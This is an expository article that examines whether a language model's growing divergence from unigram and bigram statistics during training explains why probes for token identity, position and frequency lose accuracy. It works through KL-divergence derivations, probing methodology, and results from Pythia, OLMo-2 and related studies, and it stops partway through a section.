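# Does worsening fit to low-order statistics explain why probes for surface features lose accuracy during training?

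## The claim and the measurements behind it

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. To study how a model changes during training, researchers save copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints, and run the same measurements on each copy. Such measurements show that a model's predictions resemble the frequencies of words and short word sequences early in training and later move away from them. In some models, a small classifier that takes the network's internal state as input also becomes less accurate, at later checkpoints, at identifying the word the network has just processed.

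It is natural to read the two as one event. A network has limited room. At first it fills that room with cheap statistics, and once it starts to pick up grammar, topic and long-range dependencies it needs the space for those, so the surface detail goes. Spelled out, that story contains three separate claims:

1. **The output claim.** After an early peak, a model's predictions fit low-order statistics (the frequencies of single tokens and of short sequences such as pairs) less and less well.
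2. **The probe claim.** Over the same training, classifiers lose accuracy on surface features, meaning properties of the input that one can read off without understanding it.
3. **The causal claim.** A shift of capacity produces both changes: the model stops encoding surface features in order to encode higher-order structure, the regularities that depend on longer or more abstract context than a pair of tokens.

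The output claim is about the network's output probabilities, and the probe claim is about its internal vectors. Both could hold for the same model at the same training steps without a common cause, so the causal claim needs its own evidence.

The claim combines ideas from two papers. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) speculated that models first learn low-order statistics which are "eventually eclipsed by more sophisticated features", and that larger models retain the low-order statistics better because they have more capacity. They were trying to explain how well models predict artificial text, and did not examine hidden states. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) examined hidden states and suggested that, as training proceeds, a model "abstracts away from rigid surface-level lemma identities". They did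 not compare the model's predictions with word counts.

### From text to prediction

Most of the models at issue are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, and every layer reads that vector and adds to it. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the hidden state at that layer. The residual stream starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that vocabulary entry. Layers then add information from earlier positions. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

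The training loss depends only on those final probabilities. Making the current token easy to read from a hidden state therefore lowers the loss only if it helps predict the next token, or later ones, since later positions can draw on that state.

Much of the evidence on both the output claim and the probe claim comes from the Pythia models, a family from the research group EleutherAI that ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Their public checkpoints are spaced logarithmically through training, so they are densest in the early steps.

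### Fit to low-order statistics

A unigram model ignores context and gives each token a probability equal to its share of the training text. A bigram model also uses the previous token. After "New", a unigram model ranks "the" above "York" because "the" is more common, while a bigram model ranks "York" near the top. In general, an n-gram model uses the previous n − 1 tokens.

The usual measure of how closely a network matches such a model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their probability distributions. It is the average number of extra bits needed to encode draws from a reference distribution P with a code built for another distribution Q.

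KL(P, Q) = Σ P(w) · log₂ [P(w) / Q(w)]

The divergence is zero only when P and Q are the same. If P is a fair coin and Q gives heads three times in four, it is about 0.21 bits. Swapping P and Q gives a different number. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) used the unigram distribution as P and the network's prediction as Q, and averaged the divergence over tokens from 16,000 held-out sequences. They repeated this with the bigram distribution as P, and again with all of P's probability on the actual token, which makes the divergence equal to the ordinary training loss.

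A model can fit low-order statistics worse without being a worse model. Suppose that after "New" a network puts 95% of its probability on "York". Its prediction is then far from the unigram distribution because nearly all the probability is on one token. This would be true whatever its hidden states contained about word frequency.

Other papers measure fit differently. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) correlates the log-probability a network gives each word in natural sentences with the word's n-gram log-probability, for n from one to five. Belrose and colleagues generated text from unigram and bigram models and measured how well Pythia predicted it. These measures can disagree, so any claim about "fit to low-order statistics" needs to specify which one it uses. The correlation uses only the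 words that occurred, while the KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. With generated text, a network could in principle detect from the preceding tokens that the text came from a bigram model and predict accordingly, even if it predicts nothing like a bigram model on ordinary prose.

### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states to predict a property of the input. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers run text through the language model without changing its weights, store the hidden states at some layer along with the correct labels, fit the classifier on part of the data and report its accuracy on the rest. They repeat this for the other layers and, in training studies, for the other checkpoints.

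A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the vector's entries per label and picks the label with the highest sum. Li and Subramani fitted theirs by ridge regression, which penalizes large weights and has an exact solution. They also trained a small neural network with 64 hidden units, which can capture nonlinear patterns. Their labels were lexemes, the dictionary forms of words ("walk" for "walked"), which are a near substitute for token identity.

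A probe measures decodability, which is how well a stated kind of probe can predict a property from hidden states. Decodability depends on the probe as much as on the model. For example, the token-identity probe in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) passes the hidden state through a linear map, initialized as the identity, and then selects the closest match among the model's own input embeddings. An ordinary linear probe learns separate weights for each label, so it could succeed where the matching probe fails if the hidden state still encoded the token but was no longer laid out like the embeddings.

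Training studies also involve a choice between a frozen probe, trained at one checkpoint and reused at the others, and a refitted probe, trained afresh at each checkpoint. The frozen probe loses accuracy whenever the relevant directions in the vector move, because it can't adjust to the change as a refitted probe can.

High accuracy has an innocent explanation too: the probe may have memorised its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. Take part-of-speech tagging, where the real task has 45 tags. For the control task, give each word form in the vocabulary a tag at random and keep it fixed, so that "walk" might count as an adverb every time it appears. Grammar is no help here. The probe has to recognise the word and remember its arbitrary tag. Then

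selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On hidden states from ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes had almost the same accuracy on real tags, but the neural network could have learned nearly any labelling.

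This check is unreliable for surface features. As Hewitt and Liang point out, a probe can do the control task only if it can identify the word from the hidden state. The control task is therefore also a test of word identity. When the real task is word identity too, subtracting control accuracy removes roughly what one wanted to measure, and selectivity can be near zero however easily the word can be read from the hidden state. Selectivity can even rise while word identity gets harder to read, if control accuracy falls faster than real-task accuracy.

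*Probing via Prompting* (2022) had a related problem with part-of-speech tags. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would usually mean it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone was then questioned in the paper. So for token identity and lexemes, a selectivity figure is hard to interpret unless it is reported with the two accuracies used to calculate it.

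### Information and readability

Three ideas from information theory help to separate what a hidden state contains from what a probe can get out of it. Entropy is the average uncertainty about a quantity, in bits: a fair coin has one bit. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the entropy of another. The data-processing inequality states that a later computation cannot add information about the input that its own input lacks. If Z depends on the text X only through the hidden states H, then

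I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; H)

where I stands for mutual information.

A probe is one such later computation. If it identifies the current token in unseen text with accuracy well above chance, the hidden state must have contained that information. A probe's failure is much weaker evidence that the information is absent. In the extreme case, an encrypted message still determines the original exactly for anyone who has the key, but a linear classifier would get nothing from it. Conversely, Hewitt and Liang point out that if a representation loses nothing, a flexible enough probe with plenty of examples can learn any task from it. So a drop in probe accuracy shows that something has become harder for that probe to read, but it doesn't show whether the information is gone.

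People can also misapply the inequality by using it to compare checkpoints. It holds between layers of one network, and only for the hidden states at all positions taken together, because a single position can gain information from its neighbours. The network at step 100,000 computes its hidden states from the text, not from those of the network at step 1,000. Information about a surface feature could therefore rise, fall or stay the same over training without violating the inequality.

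### Whose frequency?

The surface features are token identity, position in the sequence and corpus frequency. Identity and position describe the current token, which is the token at the position where the probe reads the vector. Frequency is ambiguous, and this ambiguity may explain much of the capacity story's appeal.

In the text "The committee elected a new", the current token is "new", which has a fixed frequency. Because the token determines its frequency, the data-processing inequality implies that a hidden state cannot carry more information about the frequency than about the token's identity. A probe may still do better on frequency, because a rough number is an easier target than one label among tens of thousands. Next-token frequency instead concerns the words that might follow, such as "chair", "president" or "the", and how far the network favours the ones that are common in general.

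A unigram fit compares the network's probabilities for the next token with how often each token appears in the corpus. It does not use the frequency of the current token, such as "new". A pure unigram predictor would give the same output after every token, so it would not need the current token's identity or position, whereas a bigram predictor does need the identity.

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, give next-token frequency a precise place inside the network. They look for a single direction in the space of final hidden states which the unembedding turns into approximately the unigram distribution. The component of a final hidden state along that direction gives a number λ, and the prediction then takes the form

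p(w | context) ∝ p_unigram(w)^λ × L(w)

where L(w) collects everything that comes from the rest of the vector. At λ = 1 general word frequency counts in full, and at λ = 0 it drops out. Although λ comes from a hidden state, it describes the token to come. A network could bring λ down to zero while the same vector still showed exactly how common the current token is. A fall in λ and a fall in a probe's accuracy on current-token frequency would be two separate findings, even if both went under the name of "losing frequency information".

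### Rival explanations

At least three other explanations compete with the capacity shift. Under reformatting, the information about a surface feature stays in the hidden state but takes a form that the given probe reads less well. Under crowding, the model still encodes the feature, but features it learned later lie in overlapping directions and interfere with the reading. Outputs and internal representations may also change for separate reasons, with the two declines happening to occur during the same stretch of training.

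## How a model's predictions move away from low-order statistics

A network that predicted text perfectly would fit unigram and bigram statistics badly. A short derivation gives the exact size of this misfit, which is the baseline for judging any decline in fit during training.

### What a perfect predictor would look like

Let C be the whole context, X its last token (the current token) and W the next token. Let p be the true distribution of the text, so that the unigram model is p(w) and the bigram model is p(w | x). Now suppose that after every context c a network predicts exactly p(w | c). In a single context, its divergence from the unigram model is

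Σ_w p(w | c) · log₂ [p(w | c) / p(w)]

To average this over contexts, weight each one by its probability p(c). Because p(c) · p(w | c) is the joint probability p(c, w), the average is

Σ_c,w p(c, w) · log₂ [p(c, w) / (p(c) · p(w))] = I(C; W)

This is the definition of the mutual information between the context and the next token. Replacing p(w) with p(w | x) in the same steps gives I(C; W | X), the information that the rest of the context adds for someone who already knows the current token. In terms of entropy:

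average KL from the unigram model = I(C; W) = H(W) − H(W | C)

average KL from the bigram model = I(C; W | X) = H(W | X) − H(W | C)

Here H(W | C) is the uncertainty about the next token that remains after reading the whole context, which is also the lowest loss any predictor can reach. The two divergences are zero only if the extra context doesn't help predict the next token, but in ordinary text it does help.

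No real network is perfect, but the result carries over to a more realistic case. Suppose a network uses only some summary S of the context, perhaps the last three tokens or a rough idea of the topic, and predicts exactly the right distribution given S. Its loss is then H(W | S), and its average divergence from the unigram model is H(W) − H(W | S). Add the two and S cancels:

loss + divergence from the unigram model = H(W)

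H(W) is a fixed property of the text, so when the network's loss falls by one bit, its divergence from the unigram model rises by one bit. The network's loss and its divergence from the bigram model add up to H(W | X), provided that S includes the current token.

Belrose and colleagues counted tokens in the Pile, the text collection on which EleutherAI trained Pythia, and found entropies of 2.89 bits per byte for the unigram model and 2.04 for the bigram model. An exact bigram predictor would therefore be 0.85 bits per byte from the unigram model. A network with a loss of 1 bit per byte, and whose confidence matched its accuracy, would be 1.89 bits per byte from the unigram model and 1.04 from the bigram model.

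Averaged over all contexts, a perfect network's predictions equal the unigram distribution. Averaged over the contexts that end in "New", they equal the bigram distribution for "New". The outputs still contain both sets of statistics, so moving away from them in individual contexts doesn't involve forgetting them. If a network did lose them, these averages would be wrong, and it might, for instance, predict "the" too rarely across a whole corpus. A divergence measured one context at a time rises whether or not the network has lost the statistics.

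The converse of the derivation does not hold, because a bad predictor can also be far from the unigram model. An untrained network spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, so it starts far from the unigram model, moves closer as it learns word frequencies, and moves away again as it learns to use context. Its loss falls in both phases. An overconfident network will usually end up farther from the unigram model than the formula gives, without a correspondingly lower loss.

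The result also requires P to be the network's prediction and Q to be the n-gram model, but Chang and Bergen used the reverse order. Their version also rises from zero once a network starts to use context, but it does not equal the mutual information, and it becomes infinite if the network assigns zero probability to a word that has nonzero probability under the unigram model.

### Three measures that can disagree

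The derivation covers only KL divergence on real text. The other two measures, correlation of log-probabilities and loss on sampled text, behave differently.

Take correlation first, for a perfect predictor. The log-probability of a word that actually occurred splits into two parts:

log p(w | c) = log p(w) + log [p(w | c) / p(w)]

The last term is the boost that the context gives to the word. Its average over the text is I(C; W), the divergence from the unigram model. A Pearson correlation ignores averages, though, and depends on how much the boost varies from word to word. If the boost has nothing to do with word frequency, the squared correlation between the network's log-probabilities and the unigram ones is

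r² = Var(log p(w)) / [Var(log p(w)) + Var(boost)]

If text covered a hundred equally common topics that shared no vocabulary, and the context revealed only the topic, each word that occurred would be a hundred times as likely in context as it is overall. The divergence from the unigram model would be log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, but the correlation would still be 1. So a network's predictions can diverge far from the unigram model without any drop in correlation. In real text, context raises the probability of some words much more than others (a lot for "York" after "New", only a little for most words after "the"), so the correlation should fall too.

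Michaelov and colleagues used a correlation, which does not require a full distribution over the vocabulary, so they could use a crude scoring method called stupid backoff. If a five-word sequence occurs in the corpus, its score is its count divided by the count of its first four words. If it never occurs, the method drops the earliest word, scores the shorter sequence the same way and multiplies the result by 0.4, repeating these steps if necessary. The scores do not add up to one, which would be a problem for a KL divergence but not for a correlation.

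Loss on sampled text is a divergence in disguise. When the text comes from an n-gram model, the network's average loss is

loss on samples = entropy of the n-gram model + average KL(n-gram model, network)

with the average taken over sampled contexts. Compared with the divergence in the derivation, the arguments have swapped places, and the contexts are word salad instead of English. The mutual-information result says nothing about such contexts. A network that predicts real text perfectly could do well or badly on them.

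### From unigrams to five-grams

Chang and Bergen found that networks come close to unigram predictions early in training and to bigram predictions soon after. In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen and colleagues (2022) tracked which grammatical patterns networks had learned at each stage of training. Belrose and colleagues' summary of that work is that the networks behaved like unigram and bigram models early in training and then diverged from them.

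Chang, Tu and Bergen, in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, extended the sequence to five-grams. They trained five copies of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from different random starts and saved 222 checkpoints per copy. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens the networks generated were "the", a comma or a period. By step 1,000, 86.5% of completions contained the phrase "of the first". The sampling settings favoured likely tokens, which exaggerated the repetition. On a million tokens of unseen text, the correlation between the networks' log-probabilities and unigram log-probabilities peaked at around step 1,000. The correlations with bigrams, trigrams, 4-grams and 5-grams peaked later, in that order.

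The same study recorded what Chang and colleagues call forgetting, in which the network's loss on some tokens in context falls early in training and later rises. They add that this need not mean the model has become worse. A network at the unigram stage gives "the" a probability of perhaps 4% in every context, including after "New". A better network gives "the" a much lower probability after "New", so its loss is higher on the rare occasions when "the" does come next.

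Some features of the text partly predict such reversals. Token frequency accounted for 8.3% of the variance in how much the loss rose, and 5-gram probability for another 14.9%. The loss rose less for tokens that were frequent or that 5-gram statistics made likely. Networks seem to revise their predictions mainly where low-order statistics are a poor guide.

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, used a looser comparison. Each rule takes the last few tokens of the context and keeps each one, drops it, or treats it as a wildcard that any token can match. The rule then predicts from the training-data counts for the resulting pattern. For every context, he looked for the rule closest to the network's prediction, measuring distance as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which runs from 0 to 1. The network's top choice matched the rules' top choice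 79% of the time on a corpus of simple children's stories and 68% of the time on Wikipedia. He reports that over training, "easier rules are eventually supplanted by more complex ones".

These percentages somewhat overstate how well the rules match the network's predictions, because the rule is chosen after seeing the network's answer, from 378 distinct rules that use up to seven tokens of context. Nguyen states that this analysis describes the predictions without explaining them.

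The broadest evidence comes from Michaelov and colleagues, who tested 1,418 checkpoints on words in natural sentences from a web corpus, excluding sentences that also occurred in the models' training data. The checkpoints came from transformers and two other architectures, Mamba (a state-space model) and RWKV (a recurrent network), which carry a running state from token to token instead of looking back over earlier positions. Only the Pythia transformers covered a wide range of sizes. The Mamba and RWKV models had 130 and 169 million parameters, respectively, and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

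In every model, the correlation with n-gram log-probability peaked first for unigrams and then for progressively longer sequences, up to five-grams. Michaelov and colleagues also showed that the correlation with shorter n-grams dropped as the correlation with longer ones rose. The drop was greater in larger models.

Architecture made little difference. The Mamba, RWKV and transformer models trained on the same batches in the same order gave log-probabilities that correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher at every checkpoint from step 80 on. This suggests that the cause is the task and the text more than anything specific to transformers.

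Word frequency, 5-gram probability and meaning are correlated, so Michaelov and colleagues tried to separate them in a second experiment. At each checkpoint, they fitted a linear regression to predict the network's log-probability for a word from the word's unigram log-probability, its 5-gram log-probability, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. They computed this similarity from separately trained word vectors. They found three phases.

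1. The weight on unigram log-probability climbs steeply from about zero. The weight on semantic similarity rises with it, while the weight on 5-gram log-probability dips slightly below zero.
2. The unigram weight falls and the 5-gram weight rises sharply.
3. The weights change more slowly and start to settle.

When the unigram weight peaked, the three quantities together explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in the networks' log-probabilities (R² of 0.86 to 0.98). The share then dropped, but it was still at least half at the end of training, even in the largest models, which limits how far the predictions moved away from these crude quantities. These figures are for the whole regression, so they don't show how much word frequency explains on its own.

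The explained share fell most in the largest Pythia models. Those models also began to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks during the third phase, as one would expect if their predictions moved away from n-gram statistics because they had learned better ways to predict text.

Michaelov and colleagues note that the 5-gram weight usually rises when the unigram weight falls, and they suggest some degree of competition between the two. The regression would produce the same pattern for any model that went from tracking word frequency to tracking longer contexts, however much spare capacity it had, so the pattern doesn't show that the two compete for capacity. Unigram and 5-gram scores overlap, and as the 5-gram score becomes the better predictor of the network's output, the regression shifts weight to it from the unigram score.

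The unigram weight stays above zero even late in training. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the networks still overweight word frequency, predicting common words more strongly than the 5-gram probabilities warrant. This fits other work they cite, in which bigram circuits persist through training and large models keep predicting common phrases where those phrases are wrong.

Still, a positive unigram weight is weaker evidence of a bias than it may seem. Most five-word sequences are rare or absent even in a huge corpus, so the 5-gram score is often a poor estimate of the true probability, and word frequency provides additional information about it. Even a perfect predictor might well have a positive unigram weight in the same regression. Whether or not the model is biased, the positive weight is evidence against the idea that it has discarded word frequencies.

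The timing of the phases is less regular than their order. Larger Pythia models go through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but of the two GPT-2 sizes in the study, the larger went through them later. The number of training tokens doesn't explain the timing either. The models trained on OpenWebText, a smaller web corpus, generally entered the phases in fewer steps than Pythia, even though each step covered only half a million tokens, compared with Pythia's two million. The timing of the phases therefore has to be compared with probe curves from the same models.

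### Why sampled text gives a different answer

Belrose and colleagues started from the distributional simplicity bias, the hypothesis that networks first exploit simple statistics of their data, such as averages and pairwise correlations, and only later more complex ones. To apply it to text, they proved that an n-gram frequency is a moment of order n, in the same sense that a mean is a first-order moment and a covariance a second-order one. If each token is written as a vector with a 1 in its own slot of the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, the average of these vectors is the list of unigram frequencies. The average product of two slots at neighbouring positions is the frequency of the corresponding pair of tokens.

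Pythia's loss on the sampled text reached a low between steps 64 and 256, when the models had seen roughly 130 to 500 million tokens. It rose until about step 1,024 and then fell again. The loss reached its low earlier on unigram samples than on bigram samples. Neither a different random seed nor a longer learning-rate warm-up consistently changed the overall shape of the loss curve.

We would expect the rise from step 256 to step 1,024 if the network is beginning to use longer context. Longer context helps predict real text, but in a bigram sample the tokens before the current one are noise, so a network that relies on them will do worse. Belrose and colleagues attribute the later fall to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the input without any change to the network's weights. If a network can detect from earlier tokens that a sequence is bigram noise, its loss should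 fall along the sequence.

The paper checked this in the 12-billion-parameter model at four checkpoints. Early in training, the loss was the same at every position. At later checkpoints it fell as the sequence went on, though for bigram samples this appeared only after step 1,000. Four checkpoints are too few to date the change precisely, and the paper calls the evidence correlational. Its experiments on image classifiers lend the explanation some support. Those networks also did well early on with synthetic images that matched only the simple statistics of each class, then got worse, often ending below chance. They did not improve again, which fits the explanation because an image classifier sees one picture at a time and has no sequence to learn from.

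In smaller Pythia models, loss on the samples also started to rise again late in training. Belrose and colleagues made their remark about capacity when discussing this rise, speculating that the pattern "may arise from a form of 'catastrophic forgetting'", but no experiment in the paper tests the idea.

The remark seems to conflict with the correlations. Michaelov and colleagues found that larger Pythia models move farther from low-order n-grams, and they suggest that smaller models stay close because of their limited capacity. The remark instead uses capacity to explain why larger Pythia models fit low-order statistics better. According to Michaelov and colleagues, the KL divergences that Belrose and colleagues plotted for Pythia agree with the correlations, so the discrepancy is limited to the loss on sampled text.

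The derivation explains the result on real text, where a larger model predicts better and so must be farther from the unigram and bigram models. On sampled text, a larger model may need less context to identify the kind of text it is given. Neither explanation requires n-gram features to have been lost or kept.

The late rise in the small models is the best candidate for real forgetting in these results. "Catastrophic forgetting" usually means that a network trained on a second task loses its skill at the first. Pythia had no second task, and its training text came from the same collection throughout. Bigram statistics remained useful in every batch, so there was always some pressure to keep them. The small models may instead have become worse at inferring the pattern of a sequence, or worse at strange text in general. Averaging their predictions over real text and comparing the result with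 corpus frequencies would help distinguish these possibilities from forgetting, since a network that had lost its word frequencies would get the averages wrong.

The image experiments also bear on whether networks drop simple statistics because they lack capacity. Belrose and colleagues trained two of the architectures at five sizes each and found that size had very little effect on the curves. If limited capacity were the cause, the smaller networks should have dropped these statistics sooner or more completely. This is only weak evidence against the capacity explanation for language models, because image classifiers are very different from them.

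### Tokens that need long contexts come late

All these studies compare networks with n-grams of five tokens or fewer (seven or eight for Nguyen's rules). Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked at much longer contexts. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens and tracked its loss on individual tokens in a held-out set. A typical token's loss stays on a plateau, drops over a fairly short stretch of training, and settles on a lower plateau. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and took the midpoint of the drop as its learning time.

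For each token they also calculated a dependency length, the shortest context that recovers 90% of the predictive performance available from the full context. Average learning time rose steadily with dependency length, from tokens that need only a few words of context to tokens that need more than 256. Frequent tokens were learned earlier than rare ones. The two trends come from separate analyses, and rare words may well need more context, so it is unclear how much of the delay is due to dependency length alone.

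This result concerns the order of learning, and Wang and colleagues did not measure fit to n-gram models, but it suggests why the divergence grows. Learning to predict a token that needs only two words of context hardly separates a network from a trigram model. The separation is larger when the token needs 200 words of context, because no short n-gram model can make the same improvement, and networks are still learning to predict such tokens late in training.

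Wang and colleagues allowed their curves to rise as well as fall, to catch cases that look like forgetting, but in the pattern they describe as typical, the loss falls to a lower plateau and stays there. A network can therefore keep moving away from the bigram model on average, as it gets better at tokens the bigram model could never predict, while still predicting "York" after "New" just as it did at step 1,000.

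## How probe accuracy for token identity, position and frequency changes during training

The evidence that outputs move away from low-order statistics comes from well over a thousand checkpoints. There is much less evidence on probes. Li and Subramani followed a word-identity probe through the training of two models, and its accuracy fell in both. The position studies discussed below compare layers of trained models rather than stages of training, and frequency can only be examined indirectly, through token identity.

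### Depth and training

A(ℓ, t) is the accuracy of a probe fitted to layer ℓ at training step t. Accuracy declines over depth if A falls as ℓ increases at a fixed step, and over training if A falls as t increases at a fixed layer. The claim that probes for surface features lose accuracy is about training, but most published probing results are about depth.

A decline in probe accuracy from layer to layer does not imply a decline during training, or vice versa. Accuracy could fall by half between the first layer and the last at step 1,000, and the curve of accuracy against depth could be exactly the same at step 500,000. Accuracy could also drop by ten points at every layer during training, which would lower the curve without changing its shape.

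Probe accuracy should decline somewhat with depth in any model that predicts the next token, because the residual stream starts as a vector for the current token and has to end as a vector that yields scores for the next one. This does not imply anything about how a given layer changes as training continues.

Before training, the token embeddings are random vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of both models that Li and Subramani followed, two random vectors typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Even the closest of several thousand others would reach only about 0.06, while a vector's similarity with itself is 1. A linear probe on the embeddings should therefore identify nearly every token before the network has learned anything. Because the input already contains token identity, training can only preserve it or make it harder to read, so an untrained network is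 the natural baseline for any decline.

### Lexeme accuracy in OLMo-2 and Pythia

For English, Li and Subramani took 54,816 nouns, verbs and adjectives from the Georgetown University Multilayer corpus, a collection of annotated texts from various genres. These words covered 7,848 lexemes and 11,720 distinct word forms. They used 70% of the words to fit the probes, 10% to choose settings and 20% to test. They ran each word's sentence through the model and recorded the residual stream at the word's last token after every layer. One set of probes predicted the lexeme from this vector, and another predicted the inflection from eight categories, such as plural, past and comparative.

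They refitted the probes at each checkpoint they used from Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B, an open model. The OLMo-2-7B checkpoints were between steps 5,000 and 734,000 of a 928,000-step run.

In both models, lexeme accuracy peaked early and then slowly declined, while inflection accuracy stayed high at every layer and checkpoint. Li and Subramani plot these curves but don't tabulate the values, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

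The results for the finished models limit how large the drop in accuracy could have been. Averaged over all layers, the linear probe on the finished Pythia-6.9B picked the right lexeme for 85.6% of nouns, 92.6% of verbs and 83.6% of adjectives. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, the layer average cannot have fallen by more than about 14 points for nouns, 7 for verbs and 16 for adjectives. For OLMo-2-7B, final accuracy was 79.8%, 87.5% and 79.4%, which allows for drops of up to about 20, 13 and 21 points. Individual layers may have lost more than the average. Still, at a typical layer of either finished model, a linear probe picks the right lexeme out of thousands for most words, so if a capacity shift removes surface features, it leaves most of the information about lexeme identity in place.

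The timing also complicates the capacity explanation. OLMo-2-7B saw about 4 trillion tokens in its 928,000 steps, or roughly 4.3 million per step, so the earliest probed checkpoint comes after about 22 billion tokens. Pythia's loss on text sampled from unigram and bigram models reached its lowest point after 130 to 500 million tokens. If OLMo-2 goes through this stage at a similar point, the stage ended long before the first probe measurement, and the OLMo-2 curve can't show whether lexeme accuracy began to fall when the model's predictions began to move away from bigrams.

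The remaining evidence is that as a model's loss falls, its divergence from the n-gram models slowly grows while lexeme accuracy slowly declines. But almost any quantity that changes steadily during training, perhaps the size of the weights or the score on a reading test, would match the divergence as well as lexeme accuracy does. A sharper test would compare the turning points of the two trends, or compare models in which the divergence grows at different speeds.

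Li and Subramani mostly emphasise that models separate lexical from inflectional information early and keep that separation throughout training. The curves do show this contrast between the two kinds of label from the first checkpoints on, but the lexeme curve also falls somewhat while the contrast persists.

### Accuracy across the layers

In fully trained English models, the linear probe's lexeme accuracy was mostly between 80% and 100% in the early layers and fell towards the last. It fell most steeply in DeBERTa-v3-Large, a model that reads text in both directions, from about 90% to 30%. Pythia-6.9B lost much less accuracy in its deeper layers. Inflection accuracy stayed above 90% almost everywhere.

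Li and Subramani also probed the attention heads' outputs separately from the residual stream. In the middle layers, lexeme accuracy fell to between 20% and 40% on the attention outputs but stayed between 60% and 90% on the residual stream. This makes sense if deeper layers mostly inherit word identity from earlier ones. Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so the original embedding can remain readable many layers later even if no later layer writes it again.

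The Turkish results show a complication. The table gives linear-probe figures for two finished models, Goldfish Turkish (124 million parameters, trained only on Turkish) and the multilingual Qwen2.5-7B. The control column is lexeme accuracy minus selectivity.

| Depth | Goldfish: lexeme accuracy | Goldfish: selectivity | Goldfish: control accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B: lexeme accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
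| 0% | 97.8% | −0.2 | 98.0% | 53.1% |
| 25% | 97.3% | 0.8 | 96.5% | 97.4% |
| 50% | 96.8% | 7.4 | 89.4% | 87.8% |
| 75% | 92.1% | 8.9 | 83.2% | 83.9% |
| 100% | 61.4% | 14.4 | 47.0% | 77.7% |

In Qwen2.5-7B, lexeme accuracy starts at 53%, rises to 97% a quarter of the way through the layers and then declines. The low start and the rise are probably due to the tokenizer, which may split a Turkish word such as *evlerinizden* ("from your houses") into several pieces. The probe reads the vector at the last piece, and in the lowest layers this vector represents only the ending, not the stem *ev*. A few layers later, attention has added information from the earlier pieces. Goldfish's vocabulary was presumably built from Turkish text and holds more whole words, so Goldfish would have fewer pieces to combine.

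English has the same problem on a smaller scale. Pythia's tokenizer splits 39% of the English test words and OLMo-2's splits 36%, and for those words the lexeme differs from the current token. A probe could fail to identify the word even if the last piece were perfectly decodable, and its accuracy could rise simply because the network had learned to join the pieces. Some of the early rise to peak accuracy may come from this. The later decline could likewise come from split words alone, with token identity still as decodable as before. Reporting the curves separately for whole and split words would show whether it does.

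*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) used linear probes for token identity itself, each with one output for every entry in the model's vocabulary (about 32,000 for Llama-2-7b and 128,000 for Llama-3-8b). Separate probes predicted the current token, the three before it and the one after, from every layer, from the embeddings and from the final output. The paper compares layers and positions rather than training checkpoints. Fitting the same probes at a series of checkpoints would show whether they lose accuracy for the current token during training. The probes for earlier tokens would show whether a network stores more about its context as it stores less about the current token.

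### What control accuracy measures

Li and Subramani found that selectivity was close to zero for lexemes in almost every model, but between 40 and 60 points for inflection in most languages. They conclude that lexical retrieval relies on memorisation, while inflection follows general rules. They add that the lexeme result is perhaps unsurprising, because the task has thousands of classes, many of them rare.

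In Goldfish, word identity gets harder to decode from the first layer to the last, with lexeme accuracy falling by 36 points. Selectivity still rises by almost 15 points because control accuracy falls by 51.

If the random labels are assigned to word forms, as in Hewitt and Liang's design, control accuracy is a closer measure of token identity than lexeme accuracy is, because the lexeme task gives "walk" and "walked" the same label. In that case, probes on Goldfish lose the ability to recover the exact form sooner than the lexeme, as one would expect if the vectors for different forms of a word move closer together in the deeper layers.

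By the same arithmetic, if selectivity rose between two training checkpoints while lexeme accuracy fell, word forms would have become harder to decode by a larger margin than the drop in lexeme accuracy suggests.

The Turkish figures don't quite fit this account. The Turkish corpus has 20,881 words in 11,680 different forms. Even if every repeated form occurred only twice, at least 2 × 11,680 − 20,881 = 2,479 forms would occur once, making up 12% of the corpus. When one of these words is in the test portion, the probe has never seen its random label and can only guess. Control accuracy should therefore never exceed about 88%, yet the published figures imply 98% at the bottom of Goldfish. Li and Subramani may have left out the rarest forms. Or they may have assigned the random labels to lexemes instead of forms, which would make the control task nearly the same as the lexeme task and selectivity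 near zero almost automatically. The lexeme accuracies are safer evidence because they don't depend on the control task.

### Why inflection can stay flat while lexemes decline

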